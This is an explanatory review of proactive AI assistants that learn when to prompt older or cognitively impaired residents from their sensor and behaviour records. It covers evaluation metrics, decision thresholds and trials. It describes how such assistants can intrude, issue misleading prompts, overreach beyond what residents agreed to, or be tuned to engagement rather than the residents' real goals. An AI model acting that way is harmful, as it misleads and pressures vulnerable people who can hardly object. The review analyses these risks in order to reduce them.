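# Proactive AI assistants that learn prompts and reminders from the behaviour of vulnerable residents: risks, evaluation and oversight

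## What are these assistants, and who receives their prompts?

A proactive assistant is a computer system that decides when to speak to a person or act for them, without waiting for a request. Some of these systems base the decision on a behavioural history, a stored record of the person's activities, movements, conversations and responses to earlier messages. Companies and research groups are developing them for older people, including people with dementia, and at least one product also serves adults with an intellectual disability. Many of these people live in housing with staff on site, or in homes where someone checks on them remotely.

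In a hypothetical case, a woman with early dementia rents a flat in an assisted-living scheme. For two months, sensors have recorded movement in her kitchen between about 7:40 and 8:10 each morning, usually followed by the opening of the cupboard where she keeps her tablets. The assistant has used this record to build a routine model, a learned picture of what she usually does, when and under what conditions. One morning, the sensors have detected no movement in the kitchen by 8:30, so a speaker on the counter plays the message, "Good morning. Have you taken your tablets?" She may need this reminder, or she may have slept badly and stayed in bed on purpose, had breakfast with a neighbour, or taken the tablets from a box in the bedroom, where there is no sensor. The assistant has little besides the sensor record to help it distinguish between these possibilities.

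The message is a prompt, meaning any unrequested message intended to get a person to do, check or remember something. A reminder is one kind of prompt. The woman is the resident, and her carers are the paid workers and relatives who support her. A decision point is any moment when the system chooses whether to send a prompt.

### Four kinds of system

A message about tablets could come from any of four kinds of system, which differ in how the moment of speaking comes about.

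Fixed-time reminders go off at a time somebody has set. Carers already use ordinary smart speakers this way. Crossland's *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech* gives the example of an Echo that announces tablets at the same time every morning. The speaker will do so even if the resident took them ten minutes earlier, but everyone in the flat can know what it will say and when.

Context-aware reminders wait for a condition that a person has chosen, such as the end of breakfast, or the front door opening while the stove is on. Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026), in *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, built a system that turns everyday descriptions of such conditions into working rules. They studied 233 reminders that 40 people wrote with a first version, then raised its accuracy from 45.5% to 76.7%. A rule can therefore still differ from what the person had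 in mind, but someone can look it up and change it.

Nobody writes the rules for an assistant that learns from a person's past behaviour. According to De Poli, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation by Design*, Fraunhofer Portugal Research's AUTONOMOUS system uses sensor data to learn a person's habits and then offers prompts to guide them through daily routines. The woman in the quiet kitchen has an assistant of this kind. It can fit her mornings far better than an alarm clock, but her carers may be unable to predict when it will speak or explain afterwards why it did.

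Agents also take actions. In the kitchen example, an agent might log a missed dose, message the resident's daughter or turn up the heating, much as consumer agents already send email and make purchases. A wrong guess has effects that the resident may never find out about.

Many products combine these kinds. The same device may sound a fixed-time alarm for taking tablets and also suggest a walk based on what it has learned from the resident's behaviour.

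### From Autominder to language models

The idea is more than twenty years old. Autominder, a research system of the early 2000s for people with memory impairment, started from a plan that the user or a carer entered. The plan could be flexible, for example "medicine within an hour of breakfast". One part of the software kept the plan up to date, another estimated what the person had already done, and a third compared the two and chose whether to issue a reminder. Its designers wanted that choice to balance four aims: keeping the person aware of the plan, satisfying both the person and the carers, not disrupting the day, and not making the person rely too much on reminders. Berlinger (2026), in *Building a Companion*, found that preventing overdependence is also one of the guiding principles of the team behind ElliQ, a companion robot now on sale.

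Learning played only a small part in Autominder. One rule moved a reminder to the time by which the person usually did the activity. A version that learned by trial and error when to interrupt ran only in simulation. The early field versions had no sensors, so people tapped a screen to report that they had finished an activity.

The CASAS smart-home project at Washington State University removed the need for a carer to plan the prompts. *Automated activity-aware prompting for activity initiation* (Holder and Cook, 2013) describes an algorithm that uses motion and door sensors in the home to learn when an activity normally happens, either by the clock or relative to another activity, such as ten minutes after breakfast begins. If the system does not detect the activity on time, it prompts the resident up to three times. Holder and Cook tested the predictions on records from three flats, each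 home to one person over 65 with no evidence of cognitive impairment. In the first flat, the algorithm correctly predicted 1,194 of 1,702 activities and made 526 false predictions. In the third, it correctly predicted 743 of 970 and made 1,067 false predictions.

The test compared predicted times with what residents did unaided, so a "correct" prediction marks a moment when the resident was about to do the activity anyway. It shows that the system had learned the routine, but not that a prompt would have helped. Holder and Cook also noted that people with memory impairment need prompts most but are less likely to supply a complete record of a normal routine. They suggested installing the system before memory problems begin, or having a carer prompt the person through a desired routine every day until enough data exist. With the second approach, the system would learn the routine the carer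 thinks is good.

The newest systems use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to decide when to help. *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProactMem, which uses a language model to summarise each day's events, propose regularities and judge whether the current moment calls for help. One of the paper's three tests uses sensor records from four CASAS homes, a data source that the earlier generation of research also used.

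Two products are examples of what has reached people by late 2026. The first is CrossSense, a pair of smart glasses with a talking assistant called Wispy, which won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia in March 2026. According to Alzheimer's Society's *£1m Longitude Prize awarded to AI smart glasses companion*, the glasses capture the wearer's surroundings, and the software learns how the wearer does things and adapts as the dementia progresses. Wispy can recognise a mug, talk the wearer through making tea, and give reminders about medication and appointments. The glasses will cost £1,000 plus £50 a month, according to Alzheimer's Society's *A friend in the house*. Their launch is planned for the start of 2027, so the people wearing them in 2026 are trying them out. One is Carole Greig, 71, who lives alone in London and had used the glasses at half a dozen sessions when Elton (2026),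 in *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, watched her make tea. Much of what Elton heard was Wispy answering Greig's questions, so it is proactive only part of the time.

ElliQ, by contrast, has been on sale since 2022. It looks like a small table lamp beside a screen, and it can light up and speak when its owner enters the room, suggest exercises and give medication reminders. For *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed an 88-year-old owner who likes that it remembers details about him but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. ElliQ also partly fits the fourth category, since its *Check your eligibility now* page lists control of smart-home devices among its functions.

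### Where residents live, and who runs the system

Supervised living covers housing with staff or remote oversight. The type of housing affects who chooses an assistant, who pays for it and who reads its output.

Suffolk County Council's *Care setting definitions* explains that care home fees cover food, accommodation and round-the-clock care, and that residents hold no tenancy. To live there, residents must also accept personal care from one specified provider, according to *Scope of registration*, guidance from England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission. Usually, the provider will choose, buy and install any assistant in the home, and staff will receive its alerts.

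Assisted living, also called extra care housing, gives people a self-contained flat that they rent or buy, with care available around the clock. *What is assisted living?* notes that the local authority may help with the cost of care. Residents or their families can bring in their own devices, and the output may go to them instead of the staff. De Poli and colleagues evaluated Supersense, a camera-free sensor box that texts relatives updates such as "Mum's up and the heating came on as usual" but sends none to the resident.

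Supported living serves people whose only alternative would usually be a residential home, including people with a learning disability, autistic people and people with mental health needs. According to SCIE's *Supported living as a model for housing with care and support*, residents have their own tenancy and a separate agreement for care. The local authority or the NHS may pay for some or all of that care. In principle, residents can change care provider without moving house.

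American states increasingly deliver part of such support remotely. Under the District of Columbia Department on Disability Services' *Remote Supports Services* (2025), the provider writes a plan for each person that describes every device, its purpose and its general location. A worker at an offsite base checks in at agreed or random times, or responds when a sensor signals a need, and staff must be able to reach the home within thirty minutes. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, funds the service. In Nebraska, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Remote Supports* (2025), the participant or a guardian decides where the equipment goes, and the provider maintains it and trains people to use it. Neither document covers learned prompts, but a proactive assistant could enter these homes through these services, with a remote worker already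 in place to read its output.

In group homes and other shared houses, a kitchen sensor records everyone who walks past, so one resident's assistant collects data about the others. The assistant may also mistake one person's breakfast for another's. Holder and Cook note that activities are harder to recognise when a home has several residents.

Finally, some people stay in their own homes under remote oversight. RAND's *Home sensor technology in social care reform* (2026) reports growing interest in England in using home sensors for preventive care. In the United States, an ElliQ subscription starts at $40 a month after a $250 fee, but several state agencies provide the device free. One woman with early-onset Alzheimer's disease got hers through the Maryland Commission on Aging, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. In Washington State,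 Medicaid now pays the full cost for eligible people, and ElliQ invites case managers in a brochure to identify suitable clients and complete the authorisation.

The device also serves people other than the resident. Carers can monitor engagement and set goals through an app, according to a company statement on PR Newswire. The software also estimates how well the person manages daily tasks, detects changes in behaviour and alerts clinicians when an assessment seems advisable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. The company's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that, to persuade insurers, the company had to show what the robot does for a health plan as well as for older adults, which required many new features.

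### What makes a resident vulnerable

A badly timed message can annoy anyone, but for several reasons the residents described here find it harder to ignore or correct.

Most people who hear "you haven't had your tablets yet" can check the claim against their own memory of the morning. A resident with dementia may have no such memory, and may trust the machine over herself. Capacity, the legal and practical ability to make a particular decision when it is needed, can also fluctuate. A resident who understood on Monday what the sensors were for may be unable to follow the same explanation on Thursday evening.

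Residents' reliance on their care provider can also make it hard to object to the assistant. A care-home resident who dislikes the system has to complain to the organisation that washes, dresses and feeds her, and she cannot change her care provider without losing her room. Complaining is harder still for someone who has trouble finding words, or who doesn't realise that the voice comes from a device somebody chose to install. Crossland lists the need to learn how to switch off the alerts as a drawback of one popular Echo model. The District of Columbia's procedure calls for support plans to cover "System Off Requests" where they apply, which at least gives staff a reason to decide in advance what to do when someone wants the equipment off.

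Vulnerability varies by person, by task and by day, and does not follow directly from a diagnosis. Greig has dementia, lives alone and does her own housework, yet can find everyday tasks disorienting. A man with an intellectual disability might know every bus time in town but struggle with his bank card. A resident may need to be talked through making a cup of tea after a bad night and find the same help insulting the next day. A design that sets a resident's vulnerability once, at installation, will therefore often be wrong. De Poli and colleagues warn that even the most thoughtfully co-designed products carry assumptions about users' digital literacy, cognitive capacity and the support around them.

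### What can go wrong, and how to count it

Intrusion means prompting or watching a resident when the assistant should have left her alone. A misleading prompt gives the resident a false belief about what she has done, what she needs or what she must do. Overreach means going beyond the help she agreed to, whether in the assistant's purpose, its use of data, the pressure it applies or the actions it takes.

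Intrusion is the easiest of the three to count, at least when it takes the form of an unneeded prompt, meaning one given when the assistant should have stayed silent. Suppose an assistant reaches 200 decision points in a week. The counts below are invented.

| | A prompt was warranted | Silence was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompted | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| The system stayed silent | 4 | 162 | 166 |
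| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision, the share of prompts that were warranted, was 47% (16 of 34). Recall, the share of warranted prompts that the system gave, was 80% (16 of 20). The intrusion rate, the share of decision points calling for silence at which the system prompted, was 10% (18 of 180).

Even with an intrusion rate of 10%, more than half of an assistant's prompts can be unneeded, because there are far more moments when it should stay silent than moments when it should speak. Li and colleagues report similar results for ProactMem on the CASAS homes, with a precision of 48.6%, a recall of 73.7% and an intrusion rate of 10.3%. Over four homes and fourteen days, ProactMem gave about five prompts per home per day, a little over half of them unneeded. A stronger language model lowered the intrusion rate to 7.5%. Members of the research team judged from the records which moments called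 for help, so the scores don't measure whether the residents would have agreed.

The intrusion rate also depends on what counts as a decision point. If the same assistant checked the kitchen ten times as often and still gave the same 34 prompts, its intrusion rate would fall to about 1%, even though nothing had changed for the resident. Holder and Cook left correct silences out of their results because they found them hard to define, so nobody can calculate an intrusion rate for their system. All three measures can also miss misleading prompts and overreach. A well-timed reminder may still name the wrong tablets, or draw on a conversation the resident thought was private.

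Designers can lower the intrusion rate by making the system speak unasked less often. *REMORA* (2026), a design for a voice-based memory assistant, treats a mistaken unrequested cue as worse than a mistaken answer, because the cue interrupts someone who was managing well. It therefore speaks unasked only if the context suggests a need and the search finds a relevant record. It also holds back cues that repeat what someone has just said or would voice another person's memory aloud. This caution means the system will miss more occasions when a cue was needed. That is reasonable when the cue is a half-forgotten anecdote, but one missed prompt to take epilepsy tablets may do more harm than a week of unneeded prompts.

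## How does an assistant turn past activity into a prompt?

A spoken reminder results from a chain of steps. Sensors record events, and software labels them as activities. The system stores part of that record, summarises the rest, and learns routines from the summaries. It then compares the present moment with those routines, determines whether to speak, words a message, logs the response and updates its records. Each step relies on the output of the previous one, so a sensor fault at 7:50 can cause the kitchen speaker to play a false reminder at 8:30.

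### From sensor events to activities

A motion sensor detects only that something moved near it at a certain time. In the CASAS flats that Holder and Cook studied, a program inferred activities from runs of recent sensor events. It used the number of times each of 16 sensors had fired, the time of day and the length of the run to give the latest event a label such as "sleep" or "take medicine". It had learned the labels from earlier records that people had marked up by hand.

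The program labelled between 83% and 88% of sensor events correctly, but rare activities barely affect those averages. In the third flat, taking medicine accounted for 1,248 of about 272,000 events, or less than 0.5%. The program could have mislabelled every medicine event and still scored about 88%.

ProactMem, the language-model system from Li and colleagues, works with coarser data in its home test. It receives one record for each 50 minutes, with counts of movement, the order of the rooms and any use of doors. One published example covers midnight to 00:50 and lists 43 sensor activations in the bedroom, bathroom and living room and beside the outside door. The record doesn't identify who was moving or why. Each record arrives only when its 50 minutes are over, so the system can react to a change almost an hour late.

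### ProactMem's three layers of memory

The most detailed layer holds recent events exactly as they arrived. It keeps up to 99 of them, none older than 72 hours.

The next layer up holds daily summaries. At the end of each day, a language model divides the day into segments, lists the facts of each segment and cites the events behind them. A separate check then looks up the cited events and rejects the segment if they don't support every listed fact. For example, a segment fails if it says the tablet cupboard opened at 7:55 but none of the cited events involves the cupboard.

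This check guards against details invented by a language model, but it can't correct a misleading record. The entry "cupboard opened, 7:55" matches the sensor data and passes even if it was a neighbour who opened the cupboard, looking for sugar. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists memories about the wrong person and out-of-date memories among the drawbacks of keeping a long history. It recommends that systems track each memory's source, its reliability and when it should expire.

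The third layer holds routines. After every seven daily records, a language model reads the summaries and proposes routines. Each routine has a trigger, an expected behaviour and a time window, and some apply only on certain weekdays. ProactMem then replays the stored days to test each proposed routine, which can influence prompts only after it passes.

### How few days make a routine

In the replay, a day counts as fulfilled if the trigger occurred and the expected behaviour followed within the window. It counts as violated if the trigger occurred and the behaviour did not follow. Days with missing sensor data drop out. ProactMem then calculates two scores:

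confidence = fulfilled days / (fulfilled days + violated days)

lift = confidence / base rate

The base rate is the share of all observed days, with or without the trigger, on which the behaviour occurred in that window. A lift above 1.0 means the behaviour is more common after the trigger than in general. A routine becomes active when it has at least three fulfilled days, a confidence of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 1.0.

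Suppose the woman in the quiet kitchen has had ProactMem for one week. The language model proposes that after moving about in the kitchen before 9:00, she goes out by the front door between 10:00 and 11:00. Her week looked like this:

| Day | Kitchen before 9:00 | Front door, 10:00 to 11:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | Yes | Fulfilled |
| Tuesday | Yes | No | Violated |
| Wednesday | Yes | Yes | Fulfilled |
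| Thursday | Yes | No | Violated |
| Friday | Sensor offline | Sensor offline | Left out |
| Saturday | Yes | Yes | Fulfilled |
| Sunday | Yes | No | Violated |

Confidence is 3/6, or 0.5. The base rate is also 3/6, because she was in the kitchen on all six observed mornings, so lift is 1.0. After a week, the routine of going out passes all three thresholds and is active, although she went out on only three of the six mornings.

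Lift gives no protection here, because when the trigger happens on every observed day, confidence equals the base rate and lift is 1.0, which is enough to pass. Many obvious triggers in a home, such as getting up or entering the kitchen, happen every day. Lift does help with rarer triggers. Suppose that over a fortnight she woke early on six days and went out on three of them, but also went out on seven of the other eight days. Confidence would still be 0.5, but the base rate would be 10/14, or 0.71, and a lift of 0.7 would keep the routine inactive.

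Chance can also produce a routine. If the woman had no habit and went out at random on 40% of mornings, she would still go out on at least three of six observed mornings about 46% of the time. The language model can propose several patterns a week, so one is more likely to pass by luck. The replay test is still better than nothing, since ProactMem's precision in the home test fell by five percentage points when Li and colleagues removed it. They acknowledge that the test measures support in past data, and that more study is needed on how well routines hold up when behaviour changes.

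If the resident breaks a routine two days in a row, ProactMem lowers the routine's priority. After four days in a row, it stops using the routine until a new replay readmits it. If the woman hurts her hip and stops going out, the routine remains available for several mornings. It may also be prominent on those mornings, because ProactMem ranks routines the resident has just deviated from above those that are coming up.

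### Whether to speak, and when

An active routine is evidence for a prompt but does not trigger one by itself. ProactMem looks for routines whose time window is within 30 minutes of the current time, before or after. It discards those that the resident has already carried out that day or that it lacks the data to judge. It then gives a language model up to three of the remaining routines, along with recent events and summaries, to determine whether there is concrete, timely and low-risk help to offer. A final filter blocks proposals that repeat an earlier prompt unless something has changed, such as the room or the day.

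Nothing in this procedure puts a figure on the harm of an unneeded prompt. An older approach does. Let p be the probability that the resident needs help. Let B be the benefit of a prompt if she needs it and C the cost of a prompt if she doesn't, both compared with staying silent. On average, a prompt gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so the system should speak when

pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

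p > C / (B + C).

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software in which either the person or the computer can take the first step. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz assigned values to acting and to not acting, both when the user wanted help and when the user didn't. B is the difference in value between acting and not acting when the user wants help, and C is the difference when the user doesn't. Horvitz noted that the threshold should rise when someone is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive.

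For the tablets, suppose a designer sets B at 10 and C at 2, assuming that an unneeded reminder is a small nuisance. The threshold is 2/12, or 17%. At 8:30 the kitchen is quiet, and the system estimates a 40% chance that she has forgotten. The expected gain from reminding her is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, so the system reminds her.

Suppose that this resident is easily distressed. A voice suggesting that she has forgotten something leaves her anxious for the rest of the morning, and the true value of C is 15. The threshold should then be 15/25, or 60%, and the same prompt has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −5. The system will still speak whenever p is between 17% and 60%, and on average those prompts will do her more harm than good. The estimate of p was right and the error is in C, so better sensors or a larger model would not fix it. Setting C too high is also a mistake, because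 the resident then misses reminders she needs.

LookOut let users set the values or choose the thresholds directly. A resident with dementia may be unable to do this, and a carer who does it for her has to guess how a prompt feels to her when she is alone. The right values may also change during the day. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds a language-model agent around a similar threshold and lists the assumption of fixed costs among its limitations.

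The rule also depends on p being calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 40% of the moments scored at 40% turn out to call for help. When Fu and colleagues used uncalibrated probabilities, cost-based thresholds gave more false alarms than a cut-off of 0.5. Cost-based thresholds did better once they had trained the model to give calibrated estimates. Their test data covered coding, writing and daily life, with plenty of examples to learn from, whereas a resident who forgets her tablets twice a month supplies only about two dozen cases a year.

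Even with good values for p, B and C, prompting now may be worse than prompting later. Tang and colleagues point out that staying silent lets the assistant watch a little longer. Suppose there is an even chance that the woman gets up and takes her tablets by 9:00. If she doesn't, the probability that she has forgotten rises to 80%. With the designer's original values, a prompt at that point is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. The assistant would give that prompt only half the time, so waiting is worth 3.8, compared with 2.8 for prompting at 8:30. For the easily distressed resident, waiting turns an expected loss of 5 into an expected gain of 2.5. This assumes that taking the tablets half an hour late does no harm, which is true of only some medicines.

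Holder and Cook's algorithm gives its first prompt before the resident's usual time, by a margin that depends on how much her timing varies. If she usually takes her tablets ten minutes after breakfast begins, with a standard deviation of five minutes, the prompts come at five, ten and fifteen minutes until the system detects the activity. The algorithm assumes that delays follow a bell curve. If so, on 84% of days when she keeps to her normal habits, the first prompt would come before she had taken her tablets on her own.

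Systems can also ask before they help. LookOut had one threshold for asking a question and a higher one for acting, since a needless question usually does less harm than a needless action. That reasoning is weaker for residents with memory problems. "Have you taken your tablets?" is already a prompt and can do much of the same harm, and the resident's answer may be a guess. Tang and colleagues show that a question provides no useful information if the answer would not change what the system does next.

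### Does this decision need a language model?

Running a language model every few seconds is slow and expensive, and most of the time the assistant should say nothing. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller model to decide when to offer help. They trained it on records of people working at computers, in which each event links to files, applications or web pages. The small model estimates whether help is needed and which items it should concern. A language model runs only if the estimate is high enough, and it writes the suggestion.

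Liu and colleagues compared nine types of trigger. Given one moment that required help and one that didn't, the small model ranked the pair correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model. It took 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. The language models tested were also small, so a leading model might do better. All nine triggers were poor at recognising moments when any suggestion would have been wrong, which are the moments that matter most for an easily distressed resident. The small model scored 64% on this task, where guessing would score 50%.

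A model of this size could run inside the flat and decide when to speak without sending sensor data elsewhere. It also produces a number, which a designer can compare with an explicit threshold, whereas a language model's yes-or-no answer implies a balance of harms and benefits that nobody has written down. The number would need correcting before it is compared with the threshold, because the small model's scores in Liu and colleagues' test differed from the observed frequencies by about 33 percentage points on average. The test supports separating the decision to speak from the wording of the prompt, but it included no data from care settings, so it does not show that this model would suit a resident's home.

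### Wording the prompt and logging the response

Holder and Cook's system used a fixed message for each activity and each of the three attempts, so a carer could check every message in advance. In ProactMem, the language model generates the message when it triggers a prompt. The wording can fit the situation, but nobody sees it before the resident hears it.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a person wants to do from what the system should say about it. Suppose the woman mentions on Monday that she wants to ring her sister once her test results arrive. The paper's system, Pro-Memory, would store the goal, the condition and a link to the conversation. If a person gives no condition, it leaves that field blank. When a letter arrives, Pro-Memory can act, look for more information or wait, and it decides what to say only then. This reduces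 the risk of sending a reminder that is out of date.

Pro-Memory also removes a one-off goal from its list as soon as it issues the message. Bei and colleagues note that issuing a message does not prove that the person has done anything. One notification may be enough for an office worker, but a resident who was in the bathroom when the speaker played, or who forgot the message on her way to the phone, would get no second reminder.

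Holder and Cook's design repeats the message, but cancels the remaining prompts if the sensors detect the activity or the resident selects a suitable response on the screen. Tapping "OK" acknowledges the message but doesn't show that she took her tablets. She may tap it because she intends to take them, thinks she already has, or wants the noise to stop. If the log treats all three as success, the assistant will learn from that error at every later step.

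### Learning from rewards

The resident's behaviour can change how the system chooses, as well as what it remembers. One common method is a bandit algorithm, which picks one of several options, receives a result only for that option, and gradually favours options that earn a higher reward.

*Intelligent Home Care Environment for Dementia Care*, by Chang, Kramer and colleagues, describes a bandit algorithm for people with early dementia who forget to eat. At each meal, the system can give up to three signals of increasing strength: a scent or music, then a light or a picture, then a voice or a video, which makes eight possible combinations. The signals stop when sensors detect eating, when the resident presses a button, or after the third attempt. The system records a reward if it detected eating or the resident responded positively, and uses these rewards to choose the next day's combinations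 separately for breakfast, lunch and dinner.

The system chooses which combination of prompts to use by Thompson sampling. Suppose that music, light and voice have worked at six of eight lunches, while music, picture and voice have worked at one of two. For each combination, the algorithm draws a random success rate from the range that is plausible given the results so far, then uses the combination with the highest draw. The second combination has a wide range because it has been tried only twice, so it is sometimes chosen despite its weaker record. After lunch, the algorithm adds the new result and narrows the range for the combination it used. In simulation, the system settled on a resident's preferences after 50 meals, or about 17 days.

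However, those residents were simulated. The six care experts who assessed the prototype also saw a problem with the learning period. "Having something different every day seems really confusing to me," one of them said. A bandit has to try different options to learn, but someone with dementia may depend on a signal staying the same. Experts also told Chang and colleagues that an apparent lack of response may come from missing or invalid sensor data. A loose sensor on the dining table could therefore make a good signal look like a failure.

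The same method can adjust timing. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a trial of a phone app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a person arrives at a shop or restaurant, the bandit decides whether to send a message, and it is designed to do so when the person is likely to engage with the app. Engagement is easier to measure than salt intake, but rewarding a substitute for the real goal can train the wrong behaviour. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) tests combinations of bandits and language models for wording messages. The bandit chooses among four types of message based on facts such as the person's confidence in their own ability.

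One resident produces little data, so some systems also learn from other people's data. *IntelligentPooling* (2020) describes a bandit algorithm that combines results across users and personalises its choices more or less depending on how much those users differ. In a care home, this would spare a new resident weeks of trial and error. But the early prompts would suit her poorly if she reacted to them differently from her neighbours.

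All of these systems learn more when they send a prompt than when they don't. Tang and colleagues explain that a system can observe a rejected suggestion, but if it stays silent it may never detect whether the person needed help. The salt trial addresses this by randomly withholding one message in five during the first two months, which shows what people do without a message. A care provider could also withhold some suggestions for a walk, but could hardly withhold reminders for essential medicines.

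A bandit also treats each prompt as a separate choice. Full reinforcement learning accounts for later effects, so it can, in principle, learn that a fourth reminder today will make the resident ignore tomorrow's. However, this method needs much more data, or a simulated resident realistic enough to practise on.

### Where errors enter

The table follows the woman in the kitchen through each step.

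| Step | Error it can introduce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Events go missing or come from someone else | She takes her tablets in the bedroom, where there is no sensor |
| Recognising activities | An event gets the wrong label | A search for sugar becomes "take medicine" |
| Storing memories | A summary faithfully repeats a misleading record | The neighbour's visit becomes part of her history |
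| Learning routines | A coincidence becomes a routine | Three outings in one week become a habit of going out |
| Spotting an opportunity | A change of plan looks like a lapse | She stays in with a sore hip, and the system registers a missed walk |
| Choosing whether and when to speak | The probability or cost is wrong, or the system speaks too soon | A prompt at 8:30 upsets her when she would have got up by 9:00 |
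| Wording the prompt | A guess becomes a statement of fact | "You haven't taken your tablets" |
| Logging the response | An acknowledgement counts as completion | She taps "OK" and goes back to bed |
| Updating | Faulty or one-sided feedback changes later prompts | A loose table sensor makes a helpful signal look useless |

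## Do prompts help residents do more for themselves, or make them depend on prompts?

Even an assistant that avoids all of these errors could leave a resident no more able to manage her day. Prompts help many people with memory problems finish tasks with less help from a carer, at least while the prompts continue. But most studies are small, and very few checked what people could do once the prompts stopped.

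### Three experiments at home

*Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of prompt in an iPad app. People with dementia used the app at home, nearly always with a carer's support.

The first experiment tested prompts for single actions. Eleven people sat at a table with ten familiar objects, and the iPad prompted them to do things such as drink some water or brush their teeth. Each prompt showed text, an icon or a photograph, either in silence or with a symbolic sound or a spoken instruction. Carers pressed "useful" if the person did the task or came close, which happened in 353 of 500 trials. Spoken instructions worked better than sounds or silence, but whether the screen showed text, an icon or a photograph made no significant difference. The prompts worked in 74% to 81% of trials for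 people with mild or moderate dementia, but in only 37% for those with severe dementia.

Video may help more than still pictures. The review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* describes a handwashing trial with eight people in which video with sound worked better than sound alone.

In the second experiment, nine of the same people washed their hands and made a sandwich, with each task split into one, three or seven prompts. Carers rated 82% of the single prompts useful for both tasks. With seven prompts, the figure was 92% for handwashing and 87% for the sandwich, but differences this small could be due to chance. The video recordings gave clearer evidence, showing that carers gave instructions less often when the app gave more steps. Some people used soap, which they normally forgot. For others, seven prompts were too many, and one woman wanted to turn on the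 tap and rinse her hands before the app reached that step.

Cannings and colleagues then tested whether an alert could get someone started. On each of 14 days, the iPad announced a colouring activity to 17 people while their carers waited in the next room. Video recordings showed that people began without help in 43% of trials. The carers recorded 63% in their notebooks, so carers' ratings in the earlier experiments may also have been too high. Adding a voice to the alert tone or flashing the screen made no difference. Even 43% may be higher than on an ordinary day, because people were often already sitting at the iPad, waiting for the activity.

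Once they had started, people chose the right colour in 79% of steps. Repeating an alert every 30 seconds kept them at each step for about seven and a half minutes, compared with just over six without alerts, but their colouring was no more accurate or complete. The difficulty with starting matters most for proactive assistants, since they are mainly meant to get a person started at the right moment.

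### Handwashing with COACH

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) tested a system that adjusts its help to the person. In a long-term care facility in Toronto, a camera above a sink tracked the resident's hands and towel. COACH used the images to estimate which step of handwashing she had reached and whether she needed help. It could give a brief spoken prompt, a more specific one, or one with a video demonstration, or call a carer, depending partly on how she had responded to earlier prompts.

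Six residents washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. COACH was off for the first ten washes, on for the next ten, then off and on again. With COACH on, the five residents with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without human help, up from 4.4, and a carer stepped in 0.6 times per wash, down from 1.7. Most of the improvement came from two of the five. Two others could already do almost everything, and the fifth regularly skipped the soap and ignored COACH's prompts to use it, although she responded when a carer told her. The sixth resident, who had severe dementia, completed more steps by herself with COACH, but her carer still stepped in about 15 times per wash.

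In these results, "independent" means without help from a human, so a resident who waited for COACH to prompt every step would still have scored as fully independent. The carer stayed beside the resident and prompted her as usual when COACH was off, but left the room and returned only if needed when it was on. Over about 100 washes with the system on, the five residents completed roughly 46 more steps without human help than their results with it off would predict. Yet Mihailidis and colleagues recorded only 25 steps that these residents completed in response to a prompt from COACH. Some of the remaining improvement may have come from the carer leaving the room.

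COACH detected most mistakes, with a recall of 89%, but its precision was 49% and its intrusion rate was 26%. Many of the unneeded prompts told residents to use soap after they had finished washing. One woman asked what she had done wrong, then told the system to "Shut up". Residents who became confused or frustrated were less likely to finish the task, even if the next prompt was correct.

### Reminders for the rest of the day

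Reminder apps are meant for tasks that a person has to remember to do later. McGoldrick, Crawford and Evans (2019), in *MindMate*, followed three people with mild Alzheimer's disease. For at least five weeks, their partners recorded which planned tasks they remembered, such as going to choir or phoning a relative. A researcher then began entering each week's tasks into the MindMate app, which sounded an alarm when a reminder was due. One man went from remembering 49% of his tasks to 93%, and another from 69% to 95%. The second man was already improving before he received the app, so the app may not account for all of his gain. The third participant, a woman of 59, gave up in the first week. A bug had made the alarm hard to turn off, and she still found the sound frustrating after the developers fixed the bug.

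In *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*, Hackett, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tested another app in a laboratory with ten people who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that leaves people able to manage most daily activities. With the app, participants completed more tasks and spent less effort on checking than in a control condition. In the control condition, people who checked more also completed more tasks, but this link was no longer significant with the app. The app may have taken over work that some of them had been doing for themselves, which would help if they found checking tiring but could also make them lose a useful habit.

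Larger and longer studies have found smaller benefits. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"*, randomly assigned 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment to usual care, with or without a tablet app. The app gave reminders about medication and appointments, and offered games and photographs. After 18 months, app users scored 36.3 on a quality-of-life scale that runs from 13 to 52, compared with 35.6 for the control group. This difference was no longer statistically significant under the method in the trial's published plan. About 47% of app users took both monitored medicines as prescribed, compared with 39% of the control group, but this gap could be due to chance. The app had no detectable effect on daily living or the burden on carers, and about 40% of participants dropped out.

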